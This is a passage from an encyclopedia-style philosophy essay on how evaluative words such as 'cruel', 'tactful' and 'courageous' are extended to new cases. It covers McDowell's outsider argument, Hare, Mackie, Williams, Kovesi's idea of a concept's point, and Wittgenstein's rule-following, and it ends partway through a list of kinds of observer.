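# Extending evaluative concepts to new cases: grasping the point of a concept versus following surface similarity

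## Evaluative words and the problem of new cases

"Cruel" is an evaluative word, because someone who calls an act cruel describes it and usually also criticises it. People learn the word from a few cases, usually as children, and then apply it to new ones throughout their lives. How they do this is a question in both ethics and the philosophy of language. In the second half of the twentieth century, Peter Winch, David Wiggins, John McDowell and Bernard Williams argued that a competent speaker relies on seeing what the concept is for, and that an observer who recorded only the non-evaluative features of past cases could not predict the next application. Other philosophers deny this, or say that much the same is true of non-evaluative words. A related question now arises about machine-learning systems, which also have to classify new cases after training on a finite set of examples.

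Cruel acts can differ greatly from one another. In a passage from 2000, quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, the moral philosopher Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as acts that might each count as cruel. The first is physical, the second is verbal, and the third is an omission that may hurt someone miles away. Little contrasts these with the pain of a spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into the lower back to draw off fluid. The procedure is not cruel, even though it may hurt more than the kick and the doctor knows it will hurt. She claims that nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common, and why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

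The "might" in Little's list is worth keeping, because forgetting to invite a colleague from another office is not cruel. It may be cruel to forget the one child in the class whom nobody ever invites, though some speakers would insist that a real lapse of memory is merely thoughtless.

Suppose a child learns the word "cruel" from the dog and a few similar cases, such as a pulled tail, a pinch, and a wing torn off a fly. Some years later she sees that leaving someone out of a party can be cruel too, and that the doctor giving an injection is not being cruel. She would have condemned the doctor if she had taken the word to cover every infliction of pain, and she would have missed the cruelty of the party if she had taken it to cover only blows and pinches. McDowell speaks of being able to "go on to new cases", which means applying a word to cases one did not meet when learning it.

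### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, are general. Someone who hears only that an act was bad learns almost nothing about what happened. Thick concepts, such as cruel, kind, tactful, courageous and selfish, are more specific and also partly describe their object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that not just any bad act can be selfish, since a selfish agent must give herself some degree of priority over other people.

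The label comes from Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have adapted it from "thick description", Gilbert Ryle's term for describing what people do in terms of their intentions and purposes. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had already borrowed Ryle's term. For Williams, the use of a thick concept is "guided by the world", because whether it applies depends on how things are, and also "action-guiding", because where it applies there is often a reason to do something. He thought that thin concepts only guide action. This contrast is not neutral, because moral realists, who believe that some things are good or wrong whatever anyone thinks, would say that the world guides thin concepts too. The distinction is older than the label. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952, and he later identified them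 with thin and thick terms, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* recounts.

Thick concepts such as "cruel" make the problem of new cases harder to ignore. Few people expect all bad things to share a list of features, but it seems that all cruel acts should, because the word "cruel" carries so much information about an act. "Causes pain" seems a reasonable first item on that list.

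A list of that sort would have to consist of non-evaluative descriptions, which a person can understand and apply without making or understanding any evaluation. "Square", "gold" and "unequal in income" are clear examples, and "painful" is plausibly another. If so, even an observer with no interest in cruelty could record that the dog and the patient in Little's cases were both in pain. There is no sharp test for telling evaluative and non-evaluative descriptions apart. Frank Jackson proposes making a big list of the terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of the "is"/"ought" distinction and counting everything else as evaluative, though he allows that a word such as "honest" may fall in between.

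### Extension and supervenience

The extension of a word is all the actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. The extension of "cruel" therefore includes acts that nobody has yet committed, so no record of past usage could cover all of it. It may also differ from what a particular community calls cruel, because a community can misapply the word. Väyrynen stresses that people can fully understand a word and still be wrong about what it applies to.

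The meaning of a word is what a speaker grasps in understanding it, and words with different meanings can have the same extension. "Water" and "H2O" apply to the same stuff, but people understood "water" for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry. A non-evaluative classification could therefore correspond to an evaluative word in two ways. It could be part of the meaning, so that anyone who understood "cruel" would have some grasp of it. Or it could match the extension without any speaker being aware of it. A hedonist might say, for example, that the good things are exactly the pleasant things, and present this as a discovery about goodness, not a definition of the word. An argument that rules out a non-evaluative classification as part of the meaning may not rule out one that matches the extension.

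Most parties accept that evaluative and non-evaluative facts are connected by supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement matched the first exactly in the sum stolen, the method, the customers' trust, the use of the money and every later consequence, it would seem impossible for the second to be right. The same reasoning applies to "cruel". If one person pushes in a needle to diagnose an illness and another does it to watch the patient flinch, only the second is cruel. There must be a non-evaluative difference between the two acts, and in this case the two people's aims differ.

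The principle gives a learner much less than it may seem to. Its verdicts concern exact duplicates, and nobody ever meets an exact duplicate of an old case. In the stronger form that philosophers usually discuss, applied to cruelty, it runs as follows:

- Necessarily, if an act is cruel, it has some non-evaluative property G such that, necessarily, every act that has G is cruel.

G need not be simple, or be the same property from one cruel act to the next. For the kicked dog, G might be a complete description of the kick and its surroundings, and for the forgotten guest it might be a complete description of that party. In principle, someone could write such a description for every possible cruel act and join them all with "or". The result would be a non-evaluative expression, perhaps an infinite one, true of all the cruel acts and of nothing else. But supervenience does not settle whether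 the items on this list resemble one another in any way except in being cruel, as McDowell insisted in 1981. However long the list, he wrote, there may be no way of grouping just those items together in non-evaluative terms.

### Hare and Mackie

McDowell was arguing against noncognitivism, the view that evaluative judgements chiefly express attitudes rather than beliefs about evaluative facts. In the 1930s, A. J. Ayer defended the starkest version, which held that moral statements express emotion and are neither true nor false. He accepted the consequence that people cannot genuinely disagree about moral questions, but most of his successors found it unacceptable. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that they gave evaluative words some descriptive content as well, so that speakers would have something to disagree about.

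Hare worked this out most fully. He held that a moral statement has prescriptive meaning, which he defined through imperatives. To assent sincerely to "she ought to apologise" is to assent to "let her apologise". A moral statement may also have descriptive meaning, to the extent that factual conditions for using it correctly help define its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes that even "good" picks up descriptive meaning wherever people share standards. Among cooks who agree on what makes a knife good, "a good knife" conveys that the knife is sharp. Hare thought the descriptive meaning of words such as "tidy" and "industrious" is primary and the evaluative meaning secondary. On this model, to call an act cruel is roughly to say that it has certain qualities and to condemn it for having them.

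Hare's claim that moral talk is rational, and not just an expression of feeling, rests partly on the descriptive half of a word's meaning. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, describes this half as a rule of application that requires speakers who want to make sense to one another to keep applying the word to things of the same kind.

J. L. Mackie reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the claim that there are no objective values. He was not strictly a noncognitivist, since he thought that ordinary moral judgements involve the belief that something in the world demands or forbids an action regardless of what anyone wants. He held that this belief is false. Most readers have concluded that Mackie denied moral values altogether, but Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues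 that he denied only objective values and allowed for subjective ones. On either reading, the world apart from human concerns contains no value.

Mackie then had to explain why it seems otherwise. He answered that people have a "tendency to read our feelings into their objects", an idea that *Patterns of objectification* traces back to David Hume. Through this projection, the onlooker's horror at the kicked dog comes to look like a feature of the kick. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell granted Mackie that evaluative thought appears to be sensitivity to aspects of the world, and complained that noncognitivists reject this appearance because of a prior idea of what a fact can be, without looking carefully at evaluative experience.

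In a passage quoted at the head of the chapter *Because* (2017), Mackie asked how the "natural fact" that an act is a piece of deliberate cruelty is connected with the moral fact that it is wrong. He counted the cruelty itself as natural and glossed it as "causing pain just for fun". This gloss excludes the doctor, but it also excludes the forgotten guest and the man who kicks his dog in a temper rather than for fun. These cases do not refute Mackie, because he was giving an example of cruelty, not a definition. Still, he readily treated cruelty as something one could report first and evaluate afterwards.

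The orderly use of "cruel" helps explain why both positions seemed to imply that a non-evaluative classification lies behind every evaluative one. Competent speakers agree about many new cases and correct each other about others, so presumably they are responding to something. If the world apart from human attitudes contains no values, they cannot be responding to a value. They also cannot be using the attitude to identify cruel acts, since for Hare it accompanies a description and for Mackie it is a reaction that the object has already provoked. That leaves some non-evaluative feature of cruel acts, one that is "there anyway", in McDowell's phrase, whether or not anyone has ever cared about cruelty.

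This reasoning has a gap, because speakers who always respond to some non-evaluative feature need not respond to the same one each time. They might respond to the blow in one case and to the empty chair in another. Hare closes the gap with his rule of application. McDowell thought that a noncognitivist who left it open would struggle to explain how evaluative language expresses judgements at all, "as opposed to a kind of sounding off". Mackie's position is less clear, because people could read a feeling into objects even if the feeling had more than one sort of cause. Blomberg argues that later noncognitivists such as Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn can also do without the requirement that speakers respond to the same feature each time, so it would be a mistake to treat it as part of noncognitivism as such.

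### Two pictures of going on

If a non-evaluative classification does lie behind "cruel", a natural account of what the child learned is that she noticed what the early cases had in common and applies the word to new cases that are sufficiently like them. Hare described the extension of "kind" this way. In a 1997 passage that Blomberg quotes, Hare imagined a new person who lacks the exact qualities that people already call kind but "has qualities very like them", and said he saw no difficulty in predicting that people would call this person kind too.

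How much a new case resembles an old one depends on which features the learner has words for. If the child attends only to bodily movements, the party does not resemble the kicked dog. If she also attends to how the victim feels, the party resembles it more, but so does the spinal tap. If she then considers what the agent is trying to do, the spinal tap resembles it less. Surface similarity is likeness in features that a person can list without knowing the point of the concept, and it is always relative to a stated vocabulary of features. These features need not be visible or crude, and can include pain and intention. Someone who favours the resemblance picture expects that a learner with a rich enough vocabulary will sort the cases by resemblance as competent speakers do.

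On the rival picture, the child learned the point of the concept from the dog and the fly. The point is the human interest or concern that explains why people have a word that groups just these things together. For "cruel" this might be a concern with creatures who suffer at the hands of someone who enjoys their suffering or does not care enough about it. She can then call it cruel to forget the guest, even though no party came up in her lessons, if the forgetting shows how little the guest's feelings mattered to the host. The doctor is not cruel, because the needle is for the patient's sake. The child may also notice resemblances, but she knows which ones matter because she grasps the point. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy drew this contrast in a sentence that Croom quotes, saying that someone from another culture who missed the evaluative point of a thick concept could not predict local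 use "on the basis of descriptive similarities alone".

A defender of the resemblance picture could reply that "suffers" and "does not care enough" are more features, so seeing the point of a concept is just having a better list of features. The difficulty is the word "enough". A host who forgets a guest and a doctor who does not apologise for the needle may both care less than they could without being cruel. If someone can say how much care is enough without relying on a view about how people ought to treat each other, the better list is still non-evaluative and the two pictures are nearly the same. Otherwise, they lead to different predictions about how a person would judge new cases if they knew every non-evaluative fact about the past ones but had no idea why anyone would mind cruelty.

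## The argument that an outsider could not predict the use of the word

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell imagined an outsider who has only non-evaluative descriptions of the cases in which a community applies an evaluative word, and who does not try to understand the evaluation. He asked whether the outsider could learn to predict what insiders, the community's competent users of the word, will say about new cases. He thought that noncognitivists had to answer yes.

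His reason was that they rely on disentangling, which means splitting an evaluative judgement into the detection of a non-evaluative feature and an attitude towards that feature. As Roberts explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), McDowell thought that Hare and Mackie were both committed to this, since neither believed that the world contains values for people to detect. McDowell's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

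1. If disentangling is always possible, then for every evaluative word there is a non-evaluative feature that competent speakers respond to when they apply it.
2. If there is such a feature, an outsider could learn to predict how insiders will use the word in new cases, without trying to understand why they care about the things it covers.
3. It is not plausible that an outsider could do this for every evaluative word.
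4. So it is not plausible that disentangling is always possible.

For this argument, McDowell needs only one word whose use an outsider could not predict. He can allow that an outsider could predict the use of "industrious", which seems to go with long hours and little idleness. But finding an unpredictable word would not by itself show that noncognitivism is false. In Blomberg's reconstruction, McDowell also needs the word to be one that people use to make real judgements. A noncognitivist might concede that nobody could learn "funny" or "gross" from outside, but insist that "cruel" and "courageous" are different.

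Someone who thinks courage is overrated can still see what its admirers see in it, and McDowell had no doubt that this person could use the word. His outsider, by contrast, proceeds "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Hare missed this difference in his 1997 passage about predicting the use of "kind", where the observer is a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that others esteem but does not esteem them himself. Blomberg objects that Hare assumed these qualities to be non-evaluative, which is the point in dispute. Hare also took his opponents to believe that an observer must share a community's values to follow its usage, but both McDowell and Williams had denied this.

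Fieldwork cannot test the argument directly, because an anthropologist who lives among people for a year will start to guess what matters to them, and so will no longer be in the outsider's position. It is also unclear how well the outsider has to predict the word's use. McDowell asked for mastery of the word's extension, which includes knowing when insiders would withhold the word. An outsider who calls every infliction of pain cruel will often be right, but he will be wrong about the spinal tap. Perfect prediction would be too much to ask, since insiders disagree about cases such as the forgotten guest. A reasonable standard is that the outsider should predict the insiders about as well as they predict one another.

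### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is close to a definition of disentangling. It applies to Hare's view that the non-evaluative feature is part of a word's meaning, and to Mackie's view, which holds only that some such feature must be there. Noncognitivists such as Blackburn, who do not require a single feature, can reject the premise.

McDowell defended premise 2 from his opponents' own explanation of evaluative judgement. They hold that an insider detects a feature and also has an attitude towards it, and that the detection does not depend on the attitude. If so, a person should be able to detect the feature without having or understanding the attitude.

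This is not enough for premise 2, because someone could have an ability without the attitude even if nobody could acquire that ability by studying past cases. Suppose a bank approves loans by a formula that combines two hundred non-evaluative facts about each applicant. Someone who studied fifty approvals and fifty refusals would probably not discover the formula, and would make many mistakes about the next hundred applicants.

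Roberts describes a similarly structured account of thick concepts, which draws on work by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On this account, to call an act tactful is to say that it is good and that it has some properties of a general non-evaluative sort, such as "having something to do with showing concern for the feelings of others", that make anything with those properties good. The meaning of "tactful" does not specify which properties of that sort make an act good. If there is a definite set of them, an outsider could in principle find it, but he would be very unlikely to do so without making some evaluations of his own.

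The plausibility of the premises therefore depends on what "could" means. If it means that a real observer could learn the word within a lifetime, premise 2 is false, because the feature may be too complicated to find. If it means that an observer with unlimited time and unlimited cases could learn it in principle, premise 2 is easier to defend, but premise 3 is much less convincing. Most people find it hard to believe that a detached anthropologist would master "courageous", but they have no clear intuition about what an observer with unlimited time could do. The argument is valid only if "could" has the same sense throughout. Blomberg reads it as "could in principle", so premise 3 needs the most defence.

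McDowell supported premise 3 mainly by asking whether someone could plausibly always single out the feature. Croom tries to illustrate the implausibility with an outsider who decides that courageous acts are those that show strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in peace may show plenty of determination, but he is not acting courageously. The outsider could add that the act must not be too foolish or too demeaning to others. Croom replies that the outsider would then need an evaluative outlook to tell what counts as too foolish or too demeaning.

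An outsider would have similar trouble with Roberts's examples of tact. After watching several people slip quietly out of a conversation, he may conclude that tact means not drawing attention to oneself. He will then be puzzled when insiders call someone tactful for staying and drawing attention to herself. Equating tact with politeness does not help either, because interrupting people is impolite but can be tactful if they are about to make an embarrassing blunder.

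Cases like these show that the outsider's early lists fail, but he can improve them. After the hospital case, he might write that a courageous agent must face some danger himself and must be trying to protect something other than his own comfort. This excludes the man with the babies without mentioning foolishness, although it no doubt has other counterexamples. To support premise 3, McDowell needs a reason to think that such corrections would never end, or would end only when the outsider added an evaluative word to the list. His reason is that the acts an evaluative word covers may not resemble one another in any non-evaluative way.

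### The number series

There is a general argument that the outsider must be able to predict how insiders will use the word. Insiders apply the word consistently and can tell when someone has misapplied it, so they must be following a rule, which an outsider could in principle work out. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) attacked this argument with an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, and he returned to the example in 1981.

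A pupil learning to follow the instruction "Add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, but then he writes 1004 and 1008. When his teacher objects, he does not admit to a mistake, because he thinks he is doing what he did before.

McDowell argued that nothing a pupil has done so far could show that he has a mental mechanism that reliably produces the right numbers, although it is natural to suppose that a pupil who understands the instruction has acquired one. The pupil has written a finite number of terms and has perhaps said that he is adding 2 each time, but he could do all of this and still write 1004 after 1000. Looking into his own mind does not help, because a pupil who goes wrong may have been just as sure that he never would.

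McDowell thought that teachers are right to be confident that their pupils will write 1002, and that the supposed mechanism adds nothing to this confidence. He allowed that a physiological theory might give real grounds for predicting what someone will write. But people also expect 1002 to strike the pupil as the right way to go on, and they would be disturbed if he wrote it from a habit that felt alien to him.

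In place of the mechanism, McDowell quoted the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that nothing guarantees that people will carry a word over to new contexts in the same way. They mostly do, because they share "routes of interest and feeling", including a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous and what is similar to what. Many people find this alarming, a feeling McDowell compared to vertigo. He thought they console themselves by picturing rules as rails, laid down independently of anyone's reactions, which the mind only has to follow.

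McDowell then applied this argument to disputes in which one side runs out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" On the view he opposed, the speaker must either have a formula in mind that would settle the dispute if he could articulate it, or not really be applying a concept and just be deciding what to say. McDowell answered that a person who extends a number series also depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, even though the series has a formula. Since this dependence does not stop the arithmetic from being correct, it should not, by itself, stop a use of "cruel" from being correct.

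If this works, it removes one reason for thinking that the outsider must succeed, but it does not show that he would fail. Roberts reads most of the 1981 paper as an attempt to remove a prejudice. She adds that McDowell did not claim to have proved that evaluative words lack a matching non-evaluative classification.

Philosophers disagree about how much Wittgenstein can contribute even to this limited task. *Wittgenstein's rule-following considerations and moral particularism* (2009) argues that he rejected the idea that competent speech is like following a rule mechanically, but not the idea that rules govern the proper use of words. McDowell could accept this, provided that someone outside the practice cannot always grasp the rules. Finkelstein (2006), in *Wittgensteinian Quietism*, a dissertation McDowell supervised, remarks that people have taken Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to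 support a range of incompatible positions.

### Lang's objection

In 2001 Gerald Lang argued that the discussion of rules does not help McDowell's case in ethics. His most damaging objection is to premise 2. Suppose that disentangling is possible, that the insiders have so far applied "cruel" to all and only the acts with a certain non-evaluative feature, and that the outsider has found this feature. If the pupil's first five hundred numbers do not determine what he will write next, the insiders' past use of "cruel" does not determine how they will use it next. So the outsider could have disentangled the concept and still be unable to predict its use. Blomberg agrees that the number series seems to undermine premise 2 and concludes that the argument is better off without it.

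Croom answers that Lang has misunderstood McDowell, who claimed only that if disentangling is possible, an outsider should in principle be able to master the word without the insiders' perspective. This is a fair statement of premise 2. But Lang objects that the number series gives people a reason to doubt premise 2, and Croom does not explain why it doesn't.

A better reply starts from the fact that people mostly do extend words and number series in the same way. The outsider, being human, shares the reactions that let people agree about "square" and "add 2". If "cruel" tracked a non-evaluative feature and he had found it, he could presumably apply the word to new cases about as reliably as he applies "square". The number series shows that nothing deeper guarantees this reliability, but McDowell's argument does not require such a guarantee.

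This reply saves premise 2, but it means that the number series adds little to the argument. Someone who finds arithmetic pointless can still see that 1002 comes next, so a practice can depend on shared human reactions without depending on any particular concern of its participants. McDowell's argument requires the use of "cruel" to depend on a concern that the outsider has not tried to understand. Wittgenstein's example applies to words of every kind, so it cannot show that evaluative words are special in this respect.

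### Where the argument came from

Philosophers of social science took up Wittgenstein's remarks on rules well before McDowell did. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch argued that following a rule is more than behaving regularly, because a person who follows a rule can make mistakes. He contrasted a trained dog, which has only acquired a habit, with a person who knows from what she has been taught how to go on. He saw human history as the story of people trying to carry what they regard as important into new situations. Williamson (2009), who considers Winch's reasoning flawed, writes in *Following a Rule* that one of Winch's main aims was to show that meaningful behaviour must involve some kind of understanding or reflection.

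Winch's view of prediction differed slightly from McDowell's. He observed that someone could know the statistical probabilities with which words occur in Chinese and still not understand Chinese, so successful prediction is not sufficient for understanding. Premise 3 implies that understanding, or at least the attempt at it, is sometimes necessary for successful prediction. One could consistently accept Winch's point and reject McDowell's, for instance by holding that the outsider would learn to predict the use of "cruel" very well without knowing what cruelty is.

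Williams traced the evaluative version of the idea to a seminar that Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot gave in the 1950s, where he recalled first hearing that it might be impossible to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its evaluative interest. He called this basically a Wittgensteinian thought. Neither he nor McDowell went on to defend a claim this strong, since both later allowed that an observer could follow a concept without sharing the values behind it.

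In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell argued that the insider, such as a kind person, is reliably sensitive to what situations require but cannot state this knowledge as a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, he wrote, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike their own author as wrong. For example, a rule of being gentle with people's feelings can go wrong when the important fact is that someone has a right, not that someone else will be upset. So a kind person also needs the sensitivity to rights that belongs to fairness. McDowell concluded that nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all.

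If that is correct, an outsider who wanted to predict the use of "kind" would have to master an entire moral outlook. But McDowell reached this conclusion by assuming that a genuine virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly, and ordinary speakers don't assume this. They might well say that it was kind of a teacher to raise a failing mark, but also unfair. The everyday use of "kind" may therefore be much easier to predict than a use restricted to the virtue McDowell had in mind.

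Even if insiders cannot codify what they know, an outsider might still be able to predict what they will say. He might develop a knack for the word and, like the insiders, be unable to write down how he does it. Roberts, too, separates the 1979 argument from the 1981 one, and holds that the earlier paper is not about how people acquire evaluative concepts.

Wiggins raised a related doubt in his *Ethics* (2006), in a passage Roberts quotes. He asked who could seriously believe that there is any chance of giving the "ethically uncommitted" description on which "scoundrel" and "knave" depend. Dictionaries tend to support him, since they explain "scoundrel" with words that are hardly neutral, such as "dishonest" and "unscrupulous". But his question is whether anyone could state a neutral equivalent, and the loan formula shows that a classification can be non-evaluative even if the people who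 observe its results cannot state it.

### Evaluation in general and the analysis of thick concepts

Many later writers cite McDowell's 1981 paper as the source of an argument about thick concepts. Roberts thinks this is a mistake. McDowell did not distinguish between thick and thin concepts in the paper, and the passages he cited from Mackie are about thin ones. He wanted to undermine the claim that every evaluative word, including "good", has a corresponding non-evaluative classification. Thin concepts are not supposed to have any separable descriptive content. So when McDowell applied disentangling to them, he must have meant a way of explaining what happens when people make evaluative judgements, not a way of breaking a concept's content into parts.

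Williams, Hilary Putnam and others went on to use an argument against the view that a thick concept can be broken up into a thin evaluation and a non-evaluative description. In the simplest version of this view, an act is tactful if and only if it has a certain non-evaluative property T and is good in virtue of having T. They object that an outsider could then pick out the tactful acts by looking for T, which is not plausible.

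Roberts argues that the outsider argument works only against analyses like Hare's, in which T alone is enough to pick out the tactful acts. The definition itself allows an act to have T and fail to be tactful because, in the circumstances, T did not make it good. Someone who analyses "tactful" this way can agree that nobody could learn its extension without making evaluations and still hold that the concept has two parts.

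The distinction also affects which views the outsider argument counts against. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) uses "separationists" for those who think that every thick concept divides into evaluative and non-evaluative elements. Noncognitivists are the best-known separationists, but he points out that a cognitivist, who thinks that evaluative judgements express beliefs, can also be one by treating goodness as an independent concept that combines with a description. An argument against separating the elements would count against this cognitivist too, but it may not count against every noncognitivist. Kirchin says that everyone who rejects separation is a cognitivist, whereas Roberts thinks that a noncognitivist might be able to reject it. If Roberts is right, Croom concludes too quickly from the case of thick concepts that noncognitivism is false.

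### How strong the conclusion is

The strongest conclusion would be that some evaluative words are used in ways no outsider could learn to predict, however long he watched and however many non-evaluative features he recorded. According to Roberts, people who think that thick concepts cannot be analysed into parts must accept this conclusion. On their view, the outsider's task is impossible, not just very difficult, because there is no non-evaluative classification for him to detect. His difficulties alone cannot establish this, since he would have the same difficulties if the classification existed but was very complicated.

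The examples of courage and tact give some support to a weaker conclusion, that an outsider would be very unlikely to predict the word's use. But this conclusion is compatible with Elstein and Hurka's account, on which a definite set of non-evaluative properties makes an act tactful. It is therefore compatible with disentangling, at least of the kind that Mackie required.

Someone could also read the argument as only shifting the burden of proof. Blomberg thinks that the two sides have different intuitions about the outsider, and that each side's intuition persuades only those who already agree with it. He nevertheless places the burden on Hare, who has to claim that a non-evaluative meaning is available for every thick concept, while his opponents need only one exception. A universal claim is harder to establish, but McDowell's side has not established its exception either, since nobody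 has identified a particular word and shown that an outsider could not learn it.

McDowell asked only whether it was plausible that disentangling would always succeed, and he described his own position as scepticism. The thought experiment supports that scepticism because it makes Hare's confidence about the hard-bitten observer seem unjustified. The stronger claim that the outsider must fail would require showing that cruel acts have no non-evaluative resemblance, by examining the acts themselves without relying on how hard they are to sort.

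## What it is to grasp a concept's point imaginatively

If McDowell's outsider fails, it is because he never tries to understand why the insiders care about the acts they call cruel. The insider does understand this, and according to the argument, her understanding enables her to apply the concept to new cases. To assess that claim, we need to know what she understands and how much of it someone who does not care about the same things could also understand.

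### The reason for grouping things together

In *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967, Julius Kovesi (2004) started with the example of tables. People sit with their knees bent at about a right angle and want flat surfaces within reach to write on or put cups on, and tables meet this need. They can be round or oblong, wooden or iron, and have three legs or four. Kovesi called everything that can vary in this way the material elements of the concept, so even a table's shape counts as matter. He called the reason for grouping these objects together and excluding others the concept's formal element, which is another name for its point.

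Actions show more clearly why Kovesi thought that how people group cases depends on their reason for grouping them. Suppose a man knocks over a teapot while reaching for the salt, and on another day jumps back from a wave and crushes a sandcastle. Both acts are inadvertent, but Kovesi saw no observable similarity between them. He pointed out that anyone seeking a third example would look for another case in which somebody caused damage as a by-product of doing something else, not for something similar to a teapot or a wave. People group such cases together because they need to excuse one another. To illustrate this need, Kovesi imagined a caveman, living before anyone had the concept, who spills water on the campfire while adding wood and is treated roughly for it. The need also explains which cases people leave out. A man who reaches for the salt may wind his self-winding watch by moving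 his arm, but nobody says that he wound it inadvertently, presumably because there is nothing to excuse.

"Dirt" works the same way. Custard on a waistcoat and sand on a lens are dirt, while custard on a plate and sand on a beach are not. Kovesi thought that someone who did not see why could not continue the list, however much custard and sand he examined.

Wittgenstein suggested that the things called games share no single feature but overlap, as the members of a family do. Football resembles tennis because both use a ball, and tennis resembles chess because two people can play it. Kovesi objected that overlaps of this kind connect everything with everything else, since armies have bombarded cities with cannonballs and two people also fight duels. He thought only the formal element could explain why some overlaps count and others don't.

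A concept's point can sometimes be stated plainly. Kovesi said that murder is intentionally taking the life of someone innocent for personal gain or satisfaction. This is probably too narrow, because most people would also call it murder if a fanatic killed a stranger and gained nothing, and Kovesi admitted that formal elements are hard to state once and for all. But he was surely right that a defendant could not escape conviction by showing that his method resembled no earlier murder. His account of inadvertence has a different difficulty. He said that if the man could reasonably have been expected to notice the teapot, he was clumsy and his act was not inadvertent. But applying "reasonably" seems to require the same sort of judgement as applying "enough" in "does not care enough".

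Kovesi accepted that people can sometimes recognise instances of a concept without grasping its point. In one of his examples, a teacher draws figures on a blackboard and calls the ones with a small pointed projection "taks". The pupils soon classify new figures correctly, although nobody has told them what the word is for. Kovesi then supposed that a meteorologist uses "tak" for clouds with a pointed projection, because a certain phenomenon follows them five minutes later. If he finds that the same phenomenon follows clouds with a hole through them, he will call these taks too. A pupil who had only learned to spot the projection would leave them out. So someone who doesn't grasp the point can keep classifying new cases correctly as long as they share the recognisable features of the old ones.

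The examples of tables and clouds also show that Kovesi's argument applies beyond evaluative concepts. He thought moral concepts differ from others in the kind of reason people have for forming them. It is hard to find an outsider to "table", because everyone who sits down has some use for tables, but many people have no use for "lewd". *Kovesi's Moral Point of View* attributes to him the view that not everybody has to share the standpoint behind a concept, since not everybody is interested in chess, but anybody must be able to take it up. If so, a person who has no use for "lewd" can still find out what its users are concerned with.

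### Meaning, charge and social function

The point of a concept differs from its meaning. "Lewd" and "chaste" reflect the same concern with sexual restraint, but their meanings are nearly opposite. Kovesi nevertheless thought that nobody could know the meaning of a word without knowing its point.

A concept's point also differs from its charge, the approval or disapproval that speakers usually convey with it. "Lewd" and "cruel" are both negative, and someone who knew only this could not tell which of them fits a dirty joke. The charge can also vary while the concept stays the same. Kirchin observes that "sweet" usually expresses approval, but that people who want music with some bite may not want a sweet piece. He uses "evaluative point" both for people's reasons for having a concept and for the positive, negative or neutral verdict they convey with it on an occasion, but only the reasons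 could explain why people group these particular things together.

A concept's point is also different from its social function. Suppose historians are right that the demand for chaste wives served to assure men that they were the fathers of their heirs. Someone who applied "chaste" by asking whether a person's conduct made paternity uncertain would have no reason to call a monk chaste or a seventy-year-old widow unchaste, yet people who valued chastity did both. The function may help explain why the concept spread and lasted, but insiders need not know about it, and it would be a poor guide to new cases.

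Even an accurate account of a concept's point does not always settle how people use the word. Kovesi gives the example of a lever, which he credits to the philosopher J. L. Austin. Before anyone manufactured levers, anything that would do the lifting was a lever. Once shops began to sell them, a customer who asked for a lever did not expect the assistant to look in the yard for a suitable bar. Kovesi thought the law had standardised some moral concepts in a similar way. An observer who understood only the original reason for such a concept would apply it too widely, and would have to learn the later conventions separately.

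### Williams's observer

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams pointed out that if Hare was right, any thick concept could have a counterpart that picked out the same things without evaluating them. He saw no reason to assume that such a counterpart will be available, because how people apply a concept to new cases depends on the kind of interest the concept represents.

He first wrote that we should not assume we could see how people would apply a concept to new cases if we did not share their evaluative perspective. He then allowed that an "insightful observer" can learn to anticipate the concept's use without sharing its users' values. But this observer must also "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point", and cannot stand "quite outside the evaluative interests of the community".

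Williams says that in *imaginatively* anticipating the use of the concept, the observer has to grasp its point imaginatively. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether someone could anticipate the use in another way. Williams meant his remark about standing quite outside to rule this out, but he did not try to prove this claim. He called it very plausible, and certainly possible, that some ethical concepts make these demands on an observer. He added that his argument needed little more than the possibility, because he wanted to remind moral philosophers of what an adequate account of language might require.

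Williams's observer can report what the locals say, anticipate it and even join in their discussions, but the concept may still not be his own. An anthropologist can be in this position with talk of witchcraft. Williams compared the case to school slang. Suppose pupils call a building "Weeds", and only pupils may use the name. A visitor cannot say in his own voice that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. Williams acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because the visitor has another name for the building. The observer of a thick concept has no independent term for the same things and has to use "what they call F". Williams thought that an observer who can use this phrase intelligently understands the concept.

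### Sharing, simulating, knowing and tracking

There is room for several kinds of observer between the insider and McDowell's outsider, so it helps to separate four conditions a person might be in:

- Sharing the outlook: she minds what the insiders mind, and uses the word in her own voice.
- Simulating it: she takes up the outlook in thought and considers how a case would look from there, whether or not she minds it herself.
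- Knowing about it: she can state what the insiders mind and why, as a textbook might.
- Tracking its outputs: she predicts the insiders' verdicts from their past verdicts, with no idea what they mind.

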